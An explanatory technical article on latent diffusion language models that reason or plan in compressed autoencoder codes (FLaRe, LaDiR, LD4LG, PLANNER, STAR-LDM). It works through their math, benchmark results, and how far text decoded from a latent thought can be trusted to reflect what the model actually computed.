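# Latent diffusion over autoencoder representations of text and reasoning: how it works and what can be read from it

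## Background: autoencoders, diffusion and reasoning outside of words

In latent diffusion for text, a model first transforms random noise into a small set of continuous vectors, then turns those vectors into words or takes an answer from them. In the newest systems, the vectors represent the reasoning that leads to an answer. This reasoning appears as text only if an extra network, called a decoder, translates it.

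*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes one such system, FLaRe, which works on school arithmetic problems. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the task is to find his age in 3 years. An ordinary language model would write 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21, then give the answer. FLaRe starts with eight vectors of 512 random numbers each and adjusts all eight together over 20 steps, with the question as input. It then prints only the final answer, which is 21 if it is correct, without writing the intermediate 18.

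The decoder can turn the eight vectors into something like those two lines of arithmetic. Ouali and colleagues use it late in training to check which thoughts decode to the right answer. When the finished model answers a question, the decoder is only an optional probe, and the printed answer never passes through it. If the decoder writes both lines correctly, several explanations are possible. The model may have worked out the 18, stored it in the vectors and taken the answer from there. It may have got from the question to 21 by some shortcut, so that the vectors hold a correct solution that made no difference to the answer. Or the vectors may have been only roughly right, and the decoder, itself a fluent language model, fixed the errors. The decoded text is the same in every case, but anyone who reads a model's reasoning to catch its mistakes needs to know which case it is.

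### Reasoning in words and in vectors

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate it one token at a time. An explicit chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out in tokens before its answer. For a question $Q$ the model first generates a chain $r = (c_1, \dots, c_L)$ with probability

$$p(r \mid Q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(c_l \mid Q, c_{<l}),$$

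and then an answer $a$ from $p(a \mid Q, r)$. The chain that a person reads is the very same object that the answer depends on (whether the answer makes real use of it is a further question, but at least there is no translation in between).

Most complaints about this arrangement concern efficiency. Ouali and colleagues object that compute grows with the length of the chain, that much of this compute goes to prose that adds little to the reasoning, and that a single chain commits the model to its first few tokens, so trying another route requires generating more text. Latent reasoning replaces $r$ with continuous vectors. In the systems relevant here, these form a latent code $z = (z_1, \dots, z_M)$ of $M$ vectors, or slots, and the model generates its answer from $p(a \mid Q, z)$. A latent code that represents reasoning in this way is called a thought.

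Other methods also reason outside of words. Coconut, a well-known earlier one, feeds the model's continuous state back in as the next input in place of a token, and other designs run the same layers several times. These methods have no decoder of their own. Researchers usually interpret Coconut's thoughts by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary, but Ouali and colleagues note that this recovers only fragments. An autoencoder does have a decoder, and training shapes its latent codes so that the decoder can rebuild the text from them.

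### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has two networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a small code, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code alone. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt input and the original. It can adjust both networks, or adjust only the encoder and use a ready-made language model as a fixed decoder. In FLaRe, both networks are language models and both are trained. The encoder reads a written chain of reasoning followed by eight extra learned tokens, and its final internal states at those eight positions become the code. Each position can draw on the whole chain, so none is assigned to a particular word or step.

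A plain autoencoder has a weakness if one wants to generate new codes as well as compress old texts. Nothing stops the encoder from scattering its codes anywhere in the space, with wide gaps between them where the decoder has had no practice. A variational autoencoder (VAE) deals with this by making the code slightly random. For every number in the code the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and training samples the code as $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \eta$, with $\eta$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The loss has two parts:

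$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid r)}\big[-\log p_\psi(r \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Here $q_\phi(z \mid r)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p_\psi(r \mid z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to a text. The first part is the reconstruction term, which is large when the decoder gives the original text a low probability. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. For a single number in the code, the KL term equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$.

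The KL weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms, which conflict. For example, the chain for a girl of 8 runs 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. To rebuild both this chain and Ann's exactly, the encoder has to keep their codes far enough apart for the decoder to tell 16 from 18. The KL term pushes the means of both codes' distributions towards zero and widens their spreads until the distributions overlap. A large $\beta$ therefore gives a compact, regular space in which most points decode to something, but it blurs details. In the extreme case, every text gets the same distribution, so the code carries no information and the decoder ignores it. This failure is called posterior collapse. *PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that plans paragraphs in latent space, gives it as the reason $\beta$ is usually small.

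Ouali and colleagues set the KL weight very low, at $\beta = 10^{-5}$, as do Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *LaDiR*, a system that denoises reasoning one step at a time. A rough calculation shows how little effect the KL term then has. A number with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ is well away from the standard Gaussian and has a KL term of about 3.8. If all 4,096 numbers in a FLaRe code were like that, the weighted penalty would total about 0.16. The reconstruction term would rise by the same amount if the right text's probability fell from 100% to 86%. These are therefore nearly plain autoencoders, and whatever smoothness their latent spaces have must come mostly from somewhere else. Ouali and colleagues tried raising $\beta$, but reconstruction got worse before generation got any better.

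After this training, FLaRe drops the random part and keeps the mean $\mu$ for each chain. It then rescales $\mu$ with averages and standard deviations from the training set to get the clean code, $z_0$.

### From noise to a code

The encoder can produce a code only from an existing chain. A new question has no chain yet, so a diffusion model generates the code instead. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual corruption of data by noise, so it can start from pure noise and produce something that looks like data. The network that does this is called the denoiser.

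Flow matching is the version that both FLaRe and LaDiR use. Training takes a clean code $z_0$, draws Gaussian noise $e$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

$$z_s = (1 - s)\, z_0 + s\, e.$$

The noise level $s$ runs from 0, a clean code, to 1, pure noise. (Papers differ on the direction. The $t$ of Kang and colleagues equals $s$, while the $t$ of Ouali and colleagues equals $1 - s$, which also flips the sign of the velocity.) As $s$ grows, $z_s$ moves along a straight line from $z_0$ to $e$ at the constant velocity $e - z_0$. The denoiser $u_\theta$ takes the noisy state, the noise level and the question, and training minimises its squared error in predicting that velocity:

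$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_\theta(z_s, s, Q) - (e - z_0)\big\|^2.$$

To generate a code, the model starts from noise at $s = 1$ and moves against the predicted velocity in small steps. One such step, an Euler step of size $\Delta$, is

$$z_{s - \Delta} = z_s - \Delta\, u_\theta(z_s, s, Q),$$

and with 20 equal steps $\Delta$ is 0.05. Consider a single number out of the 4,096, with a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1. At $s = 0.75$ the mixture is −0.25 and the true velocity is −3. A perfect prediction moves the number to −0.10, exactly where the straight line passes at $s = 0.70$.

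The velocity also gives a shortcut. From any point on the way, one can ask where the current prediction would end up if it held all the way to $s = 0$:

$$\hat z_{0 \mid s} = z_s - s\, u_\theta(z_s, s, Q).$$

This is the endpoint estimate, an estimate of the clean code from the denoiser's output. In the example it is −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, which is correct. The same estimate can be computed if the denoiser predicts the noise or the clean code instead of the velocity. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) states that, given the noisy state, any two of velocity, clean data and noise determine the third.

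Real predictions are less exact than this, because many pairs of code and noise produce the same noisy state, and the state does not reveal which pair produced it. Under a squared error, the best prediction is the average over the possible pairs. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) makes this point for velocities, and *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) makes it for the clean data. Suppose two chains that solve a question are equally common in training, and one number in the code is 2 for the first chain and −2 for the second. At $s = 1$ the state contains no trace of either chain, so the ideal endpoint estimate is 0, which matches neither. At $s = 0.5$, a state of 0.5 makes the first chain much more likely, and the ideal estimate is about 1.93. A single Euler step from pure noise lands exactly on the first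 endpoint estimate, which is the average. With several smaller steps, the state moves gradually towards one of the two values, and the estimate gets closer to that value.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the question's influence on generation. During training, FLaRe replaces the question with an empty token $\varnothing$ 10% of the time, so that one network learns to predict a velocity both with and without the question. During generation, the sampler uses $u_\theta(z, s, \varnothing) + w\,[u_\theta(z, s, Q) - u_\theta(z, s, \varnothing)]$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction with the question, while FLaRe uses $w = 4$, which multiplies the difference between the two predictions by four. An endpoint estimated from this guided velocity therefore exaggerates the question's effect, and the averaging argument no longer describes it exactly.

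Older papers mix code and noise differently. *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the text generator LD4LG, uses the variance-preserving form $z = \sqrt{\alpha}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\, e$, and PLANNER uses the same form in other symbols. The squares of the two coefficients sum to 1, so if the numbers in the code have unit variance, the noisy state does too. (On the straight path, the variance falls to one half in the middle.) The two forms differ mostly in scale and in how they label the noise level. Dividing a variance-preserving state by $\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}$ puts it on the straight path, at noise level $s = \sqrt{1-\alpha} / (\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{1-\alpha})$. Readers may confuse LD4LG's "velocity", $\sqrt{\alpha}\, e - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\, z_0$, with $e - z_0$, which is a different quantity.

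Mathematically equivalent prediction targets can perform differently after training. Kang and colleagues compared targets on Countdown, a game in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a total. With four input numbers, flow matching solved 73.5% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 62.0% for the older velocity target, 58.0% for predicting the noise and 53.0% for predicting the clean code. In their definitions, flow matching changes the mixing path as well as the target, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changes helped.

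Sampling by Euler steps is deterministic after the starting noise is drawn, so the same question with the same noise always gives the same thought. Ouali and colleagues fix one draw per question so that they can run all of their tests on the same vectors. A new draw may give a different thought, and possibly a different answer.

### What diffusion acts on

The phrase "diffusion language model" covers three kinds of model. In masked diffusion, the noise consists of blanks, and the model starts from a row of masked positions and fills in tokens over several rounds. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how such a model also computes predictions for positions it has not yet filled, and how these can help with the one it is filling. Each state still belongs to a position in the text, and a half-finished answer is a text with blanks. Other models add Gaussian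 noise to word embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens. Their states are continuous, but each vector still has its own position, and a rounding step turns it into a token at the end. The third kind, which includes LD4LG, PLANNER, LaDiR and FLaRe, applies diffusion to compressed codes. LD4LG uses 32 vectors of 64 numbers for a passage, PLANNER uses 16 vectors for up to 512 tokens, and FLaRe uses eight vectors for reasoning chains with a median length of 21 tokens. Only this third kind has states that do not match words position by position. The third vector does not correspond to the third word or the third reasoning step, so any reading has to go through a decoder that takes the vectors together.

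### What there is to decode

"Decoding the thought" can mean decoding any of four objects. One is the clean code $z_0$, which the encoder produces from existing text, so one can compare the decoder's output with that text word for word. This comparison tests the autoencoder but doesn't involve the denoiser, so even a perfect score gives no information about thoughts the model generates itself.

Partway through denoising, the denoiser works on the noisy state $z_s$, which is hard to decode because much of it is still noise. In the single-number example, a clean value of 2 has become −0.25 at $s = 0.75$, which has the wrong sign. Text decoded from such a state may be garbled because the denoising has not yet converged on a solution, or only because the decoder has had little training on such noisy inputs. The endpoint estimate $\hat z_{0 \mid s}$ is the denoiser's prediction of the clean code,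 and it looks much more like a normal input. But later steps may revise it, and early on it may blend several solutions into a code that represents none of them. The decoder will still produce text from such a blend, and that text may be fluent.

At inference, the answer depends on the finished generated code, which is what remains at $s = 0$. LaDiR's finished codes can be decoded into full sentences. For a problem about a man who sells DVDs, Kang and colleagues show four such sentences, which give 3 discs for the first group of customers, 4 for the second, none for the third and a total of 7, the same as the model's answer. FLaRe's decoder produces symbolic chains from the finished code without the question, so it cannot copy the 9 from Ann's problem. If the decoded chain contains a 9, either it came from the code's eight vectors or the decoder guessed it.

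## Compressing a passage, denoising the code and writing it out

The main parts of FLaRe and LaDiR appeared earlier in systems that wrote stories, hotel reviews and summaries but were not designed for reasoning. Of these, LD4LG (2022) handles passages of up to 64 tokens and PLANNER (2023) paragraphs of up to 512. Their baselines were GPT-2, BART and the first diffusion models for text, so their scores are now dated. The design is still in use, and for anyone who reads the decoded text, it matters how much of that text the code determines and how much the decoder fills in.

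### LD4LG: a short passage in 32 vectors

LD4LG has two versions, each built on an existing encoder-decoder language model, BART-base or FLAN-T5-base. The encoder turns a text of $L$ tokens into $L$ vectors of 768 numbers, and the decoder uses those vectors to write text one token at a time. The encoder's output is awkward for diffusion because it is large and its size varies with the text's length. Lovelace and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and decoder and trained two small networks between them, one to compress the encoder's output and one to expand it again.

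The compression network has 32 learned vectors, the queries $Z$, which start out the same for every text. Each of its three attention layers updates them by

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \mathrm{MHA}\big(q = Z,\; kv = [Z; E(w)]\big),$$

where $E(w)$ is the encoder's output for the text $w$ and MHA stands for multi-head attention. For each query, attention computes a weight for every token vector and every query, takes a weighted average of the vectors (after a linear transformation), and adds the result to the query. After the last layer, a linear map cuts each of the 32 vectors from 768 numbers to 64. The code therefore has 32 slots and 2,048 numbers, while the encoder's output for a 64-token text has 49,152. In the BART version, the network also scales each slot so that the squares of its 64 numbers add up to 64. That is the expected total for 64 numbers of standard Gaussian noise, so codes and noise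 have the same overall size.

The expanding network widens each slot back to 768 numbers, adds a vector for the slot's position, mixes the slots in a three-layer transformer and passes the result to the frozen decoder. Training adjusts the two new networks so that the decoder gives the original text a high probability. The loss has no KL term, so the model is a plain autoencoder.

On texts of this length, the autoencoder loses very little. Lovelace and colleagues tested the BART version on held-out stories from ROCStories, which contains 98,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events, and it reached a BLEU score of 97.6. On AG News, which contains about 120,000 short news descriptions, it reached 98.8. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share, not the percentage of texts reproduced exactly, and identical texts score 100. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the words is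 wrong, at random positions, a run of $n$ words is correct with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. BLEU takes the geometric mean over the four run lengths, which gives roughly $(1-\epsilon)^{2.5}$. By that estimate, a score of 97.6 means about one wrong word in a hundred, or one in every two 50-word stories.

BART copies its input by default, so the new networks only had to preserve that ability. FLAN-T5 does not (its BLEU on the stories was 0.7), and the new networks raised its score to 95.8. The size of the code also matters up to a point. Halving each slot to 32 numbers lowered the BART version's score to 92.4, while doubling the number of slots to 64 added only 0.1.

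Once the autoencoder works, its codes become training data for the denoiser, a 12-layer transformer. Generation starts from 32 × 64 random numbers and takes 250 steps. Unlike FLaRe's Euler steps, each of these adds some fresh noise. Suppose the current state is $z$, mixed with coefficient $\alpha$ in the variance-preserving form, and the next state should have a slightly larger coefficient $\alpha'$. The step is

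$$z' = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha'}\,(1-\alpha/\alpha')}{1-\alpha}\,\hat z_0 \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{\alpha/\alpha'}\,(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}\,z \;+\; \sqrt{1-\alpha/\alpha'}\;\eta,$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the endpoint estimate and $\eta$ is new Gaussian noise. Halfway through the schedule, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the three coefficients come to about 0.018, 0.981 and 0.11. Any single endpoint estimate therefore has only a small effect on the state, and later estimates can correct it. The denoiser also takes its own previous endpoint estimate as an extra input, a technique known as self-conditioning. During training it gets such an estimate only half of the time, because at the first step of generation there is none.

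The finished code goes through the expanding network to the decoder, which writes the text by beam search, keeping the four most probable partial texts at each step and extending them. A penalty makes the decoder less likely to reuse tokens, and it cannot write the same run of three tokens twice.

Lovelace and colleagues compared 1,000 stories generated without a prompt to 1,000 real ones using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are distributed alike. Real stories scored 0.951 against other real stories. LD4LG with BART scored 0.716, and a fine-tuned GPT-2-medium scored 0.788. Diffusion-LM, which adds noise to word embeddings, scored 0.043 with eight times as many steps as LD4LG. On AG News, LD4LG scored 0.866 and GPT-2 scored 0.820. GPT-2 also copied far more on that dataset, with 83% of its four-word sequences appearing in the training set, compared with 29% for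 LD4LG and 39% for real news items.

LD4LG can also work from an input text. When it summarises an article, the denoiser attends to the article at every step, while the decoder receives only the resulting code. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, Lovelace and colleagues generated five summaries per article and kept the one that agreed best with the other four. The kept summaries scored 31.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the real summary. DiffuSeq, a diffusion model on word embeddings, scored 14.1, and BART fine-tuned directly on the task scored 32.6. Using the real summary to choose the best of the five raised LD4LG's score to 37.2, so the denoiser often produced a better code than the one the selection rule picked.

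Most sentences in the printed samples are grammatical, but the facts and events often don't fit together. One news item puts Real Madrid at the top of "Bayern Munich's Premier League standings", and in a story a doll shatters and the mother fetches a new band-aid.

### PLANNER: a paragraph in 16 vectors

Zhang and colleagues addressed a different problem. Language models of the GPT-2 generation easily fell into loops, because once a phrase had occurred a few times, the model became even more likely to repeat it. A model that plans the content of a whole paragraph before writing any of it might avoid this.

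PLANNER initializes its encoder from BERT-large and its decoder from GPT-2-medium, then fine-tunes both. The encoder processes the paragraph, keeps only the final-layer vectors at the first 16 positions, and forms a variational code from them, with a KL weight of just $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The code's 16 vectors of 1,024 numbers each replace the decoder's first 16 inputs, and the decoder generates the paragraph after them.

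This code is larger than LD4LG's, but it represents longer texts. At maximum length, both systems use 32 numbers per token (2,048 for 64 tokens in LD4LG and 16,384 for 512 here). FLaRe uses 4,096 numbers for a chain of typically 21 tokens, or nearly 200 per token. FLaRe's extra capacity per token matters when comparing reconstruction scores across these systems.

The denoiser has 533 million parameters, predicts the clean code directly and takes 30 steps. It can generate from a sentiment label, the opening of a text, or an article to summarize. The decoder then uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the decoder's task is to convert the code into text accurately, and they wanted the randomness to come from the starting noise. Sampling words from the decoder instead increased diversity but also produced more invented details.

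For open-ended writing, the models continued hotel reviews and web pages (a subset of C4), given the first two sentences of each. The table gives the share of four-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one.

| System | Hotel reviews | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, beam search | 86.60% | 79.54% |
| GPT-2-large, sampling | 4.49% | 7.01% |
| Encoder-decoder without diffusion, sampling | 3.25% | 2.27% |
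| Variational bottleneck without diffusion, sampling | 3.15% | 2.62% |
| PLANNER, greedy decoding | 1.55% | 1.67% |
| Human text | 1.46% | 1.12% |

Sampling alone closes most of the gap between 86.60% and 1.55%, but PLANNER keeps repetition low with a decoder that makes no random choices. Its vocabulary is also somewhat more varied than that of GPT-2 with sampling. In the hotel reviews, 17% of its words were distinct, compared with 14% for GPT-2; on web pages, the figures were 28% and 25%. Human writing was more varied than either, at 20% for reviews and 44% for web pages. The advantage shrinks for summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, PLANNER repeated 5.25% of its four-word runs, more than the 3.50% of a T5 model with sampling, although human summaries repeated 5.63%.

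Human judges compared 300 hotel reviews from each system in pairs. They rated PLANNER's reviews more informative than GPT-2's in 55.1% of judgements and less informative in 39.2%, but they preferred real reviews to PLANNER's on every measure. When the models were given a sentiment label to follow, a classifier's prediction matched the label for 94.9% of PLANNER's reviews and 70.2% of GPT-2's, compared with 96.7% of real reviews.

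Its weak point is reconstruction. Encoding and decoding texts of hundreds of words gives BLEU scores between 77 and 87, a loss that Zhang and colleagues call inevitable. On hotel reviews, the 16-slot code scored 79.6, which means about 9% of the words change by the rough formula above. With 8 slots, the score fell to 57.9 and about one word in five changes. With 32 slots, it rose only to 82.3.

Many of these changes preserve the meaning, but others don't. In one reconstructed complaint, a one-night stay becomes two nights, the Mandalay hotel becomes "the airport", the casino becomes the lobby, and a telephone that kept blinking now keeps ringing. The reconstruction is still a fluent and plausible complaint, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect these errors. They occur before any diffusion, with codes that the encoder made from real text.

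Text decoded from generated codes contains further errors. When PLANNER summarised a report about the killing of Salome Rodriguez Jr., it named the victim "Delara Salome Guzman Jr.", and in another summary it placed an accident in Worsley Park instead of Wetherill Park. Zhang and colleagues report that such hallucinations mostly affect names and numbers. They say the cause may be either the generation of the code or its conversion to text, and they leave the question to future work. They list conversion errors and hallucination in decoding among the system's limitations and suggest trying decoders that do not write word by word.

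### Why a slot does not stand for a word

The slots of a code can't be read like a line of tokens, with the first slot as the beginning of the text and the last as the end. LD4LG gives the five-word passage "A dog barked. Nobody slept." 32 slots. PLANNER gives it 16, the same number it gives a 512-token paragraph, so no pairing of slots with words could work for both texts.

The way LD4LG fills a slot makes the point more exactly. Consider a single round of attention for the second query, and suppose its weights are 0.4 on "dog", 0.3 on "barked", 0.2 on "slept" and 0.1 on everything else. Leaving out the linear transformation, the query receives

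$$0.4\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{barked}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{slept}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{rest}}.$$

This sum is not close to any particular word's vector, and different words with different weights could give the same sum. The third query may also draw on "dog", in which case replacing "dog" with "baby" changes both slots. Adding "Last night" to the start of the passage shifts every original word by two positions but leaves the slots in place. $v_{\text{dog}}$ also contains information from the neighbouring words, because BART's encoder has already mixed it in. The queries then go through two more rounds in which they also draw on each other.

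A slot also can't be rounded to a token the way a word embedding can. Decoding one slot of LD4LG's code alone requires filling the other 31 with values such as zeros, averages or noise, and the resulting text depends on that choice as well.

In PLANNER too, the slots describe more than their own tokens, even though they come from the encoder's first 16 positions, where the first 16 tokens of the paragraph stand. If each vector described only its own token, the 16 vectors could not be used to rebuild a review of well over a hundred words. Zhang and colleagues also tried the last 16 positions and 16 positions spread evenly over the text, and reconstruction hardly changed: BLEU was 79.6 for the first 16, 79.0 for the last 16 and 79.8 for the evenly spread positions. During training, the encoder learns to put the whole paragraph into whichever positions are kept.

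A slot could still specialise if its query learned to attend mostly to names, or to the end of the text. Training neither prevents nor rewards this, so a claim that a particular slot holds the names would need an experiment on that slot.

### Codes from ready-made sentence embeddings

LD4LG and PLANNER train their own codes. Later designs took theirs from existing sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. The best known of these designs is from Meta. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a model that works on "concepts" instead of tokens, and in the experiments a concept is a sentence. The SONAR encoder, which covers up to 200 languages in text and speech, turns each sentence into a vector. The model takes the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one, which SONAR's decoder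 can turn back into words.

Barrault and colleagues tried several ways to make the prediction. The simplest is regression with a squared error, which tends to predict an average of the possible next sentences. Diffusion can settle on one of them instead. The resulting codes differ from LD4LG's in a way that helps the reader. Within a sentence there is still nothing to line up with words, but the sequence of vectors follows the sequence of sentences, and each vector decodes on its own. (How well sentence embeddings survive small errors is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

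*Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, a later paper by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), describes STAR-LDM, which takes the opening of a text, generates a plan for the continuation by diffusion, and then writes the continuation token by token. The plan is a single vector of 768 numbers, like those the sentence encoder Sentence-T5 computes from text. In training, the encoder computes this vector from the real continuation, and the model jointly learns to remove noise from the vector and to write the continuation given the opening and the noisy vector. At inference, the model generates the plan in 50 denoising steps.

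The language model GPT-2-large helps denoise the plan and also writes the text. A linear map and a small transformer turn the noisy plan into eight vectors, which GPT-2 processes after the opening as if they were tokens. Another small transformer turns GPT-2's output at those eight positions into the denoiser's prediction. When the plan is finished, GPT-2 takes it as input in the same way and generates the continuation in ordinary words. Sentence-T5 was not trained to reconstruct texts, and its vectors mostly leave out exact phrasing, so the plan can supply the gist of a continuation while GPT-2 determines the wording.

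STAR-LDM's continuations of web text scored 94.6 out of 100 on MAUVE, compared with 85.2 for GPT-2-large alone. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged endings for 200 short stories on coherence and commonsense reasoning, it preferred STAR-LDM's to those of the larger GPT-2-XL over 70% of the time.

A multiple-choice test comes closer to separating the plan from the prose. Lovelace and colleagues encoded each candidate answer as a plan and measured how well the denoiser could remove noise from it, given the question. Choosing the answer with the smallest error was correct 47.0% of the time on average across eight benchmarks, compared with 41.5% for choosing by word probability and 43.6% for GPT-2-large alone. The plan evidently carries useful information about which answers make sense. However, the denoising runs through GPT-2 and the answer vectors come from another pretrained model, so the 47.0%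 cannot be credited to diffusion alone. The advantage also did not hold on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, choosing by denoising error scored 37.9%, below the 44.0% for word probability.

### How much of the text comes from the code

Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, object that LD4LG and PLANNER treat diffusion mostly as preparation for a powerful autoregressive decoder. If the decoder could write good prose from almost any input, good prose would be weak evidence that the denoiser had done its job. (In their own system, Cosmos, the decoder predicts all tokens at once, so it cannot lean on words it has already written.)

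The difficulty is visible in the formula for the decoder's output. For a text $w$ and a code $z$,

$$\log p(w \mid z) = \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, z).$$

Each word the decoder writes depends on both the code and the words before it. In a football report, a good decoder hardly needs the code to write "Madrid" after "Real".

The way the two systems work answers part of the objection. Neither decoder sees the prompt, and both choose words by a fixed rule, so two different outputs must come from two different codes. Zhang and colleagues generated two hotel reviews from the same random seed, one with a negative label and one with a positive label. Both describe a La Quinta by a freeway and mention the bed sheets and the air conditioning, but the guest can hear the traffic in the negative review, while the soundproofing is excellent in the positive one. The label acts only on the denoiser,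 so the denoiser must have caused the differences between the reviews.

But that argument covers only the differences between texts. If both reviews had praised the friendly staff, the praise could have come from the codes or from the decoder, which might write the same thing about any hotel.

Changing the denoiser while keeping the decoder gives some idea of how well a decoder can compensate for poor codes. When Lovelace and colleagues removed self-conditioning from LD4LG, MAUVE fell from 0.716 to 0.480, and perplexity, which measures how improbable another language model finds the text, rose from 30.6 to 79.3. BART's decoder evidently could not turn poor codes into good stories. PLANNER was less sensitive to changes in denoising. Its hotel reviews had a perplexity of 53.2 with 5 denoising steps and 47.1 with 50 steps, close to the 47.6 of real reviews. Either five steps already give a good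 code or GPT-2's decoder makes up for a poor one, and we can't tell which from perplexity.

The table above includes two systems without diffusion, which allow a more direct comparison. Both start from the same BERT and GPT-2 models as PLANNER and produce less repetitive text than GPT-2-large, which suggests that much of the improvement over GPT-2-large does not need diffusion. PLANNER still had the lowest repetition, although it wrote longer hotel reviews than either. Judges also found its reviews more relevant than those of the variational system (50.7% to 39.3%), but no more human-like (40.0% to 40.7%). The comparison is imperfect because the systems without diffusion sampled their words. Still, the results are consistent with the denoiser mostly affecting what a review is about and the decoder mostly affecting how natural it sounds.

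STAR-LDM allows a measurement word by word. Its decoder practised with plans at every noise level, so it can also write from a plan of pure noise, which contains no information. Lovelace and colleagues took an opening about a visit to a carnival and two real continuations, and computed for each token

$$\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, z_0) - \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, e),$$

the gain from having the clean plan $z_0$ in place of noise $e$. (The opening counts as part of the earlier words.) In a continuation about winning a fish, the largest gains went to "ring toss", "gold fish", "named" and "Flash", the fish's name. In the other, they went to words such as "lost", "mirrors" and "funnel". Suppose the plan raises the probability of "Flash" from 0.001 to 0.2: the gain is 5.3. If it raises the probability of "a" from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is only 0.05. A score for the whole text would hide this difference.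 The test used two continuations and plans made from the real text, though, and a plan that the denoiser generates may fix such details less firmly.

The same sum is less reassuring for decoded reasoning. In the chain for Ann's problem, 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21, a decoder that isn't given the question has to get the 9 from the code. But once it has written "9 × 2 =", a decoder that has learned arithmetic will almost certainly write 18, whether the code contains an 18, a 16 or no intermediate result. The gain for that token would be close to zero even if the code did contain the 18, because the gain measures only what the code adds to the text already written.

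## What makes a latent space decodable and easy to generate

A generated code almost never exactly matches one the encoder would produce. The sampler takes a limited number of steps, each with a small error, and a new question may have no existing chain whose code could serve as a target. The decoder therefore receives codes that are only close to the encoder's, and whether it still produces the right text depends on how training has arranged the codes.

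Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for PLANNER's latent space. Low conversion error means that decoding a text's code should return nearly the same text. Local smoothness means that small changes to a text should barely change its code, and vice versa. Distributional smoothness means that the codes of all texts together should form a distribution that a diffusion model can learn, and that codes between those of real texts should decode to sensible text. Low conversion error makes the other two harder to meet. An encoder that preserves every word has to keep "one night" distinct from "two nights", and the denoiser can get each such distinction wrong.

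Ready-made sentence embeddings show what can go wrong when a latent space isn't smooth. SONAR, the sentence encoder behind Large Concept Models, can reconstruct ordinary sentences well. But when Barrault and colleagues added noise to SONAR vectors and decoded them, even a little noise could destroy much of the meaning, especially in long sentences. They compared the decoded sentences with the originals using both BLEU and a separate sentence encoder, so harmless rewording can't explain the whole loss. A model can therefore predict the next sentence's vector with only a small error and still produce the wrong sentence. Fine-tuning the decoder on noisy vectors made it more tolerant of noise.

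### Accurate codes that are hard to generate

For reasoning, the most detailed evidence comes from FLaRe. Ouali and colleagues trained many autoencoders, then trained a denoiser on the codes of each. They measured reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of held-out chains that the decoder returns word for word from the encoder's code. They also measured two kinds of accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 school word problems in its test set. Direct accuracy is the share of correct answers that the model gives from its generated thoughts, and decoded accuracy is the share of correct answers in the text that the decoder writes from the same thoughts. The table shows the effect of changing the size of the code.

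| Slots × numbers per slot | Reconstruction | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 256 | 93.7% | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| 8 × 512 | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 8 × 768 | 96.4% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 16 × 512 | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 × 512 | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

With 32 slots the autoencoder reconstructs its input nearly perfectly, yet the model answers only about half as many problems as with eight. The decoded accuracy falls just as steeply, and most of the thoughts no longer decode to a solution, so the problem can't lie only in how the model gets an answer from a good thought. Ouali and colleagues explain that the denoiser has to build the whole code from the question alone, so every detail the code preserves is one more to generate.

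Across 66 autoencoders that varied in size, corruption, training data and several other respects, the correlation between reconstruction and decoded accuracy was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with that many points. This figure pools nine different sweeps, so it doesn't show that reconstruction is unimportant. Enlarging the code from 8 × 256 to 8 × 512 improves reconstruction and both accuracies, while going on to 32 slots improves only reconstruction. A code has to hold enough information to solve the problem, but beyond that point, better reconstruction is a weak predictor of how the system will perform.

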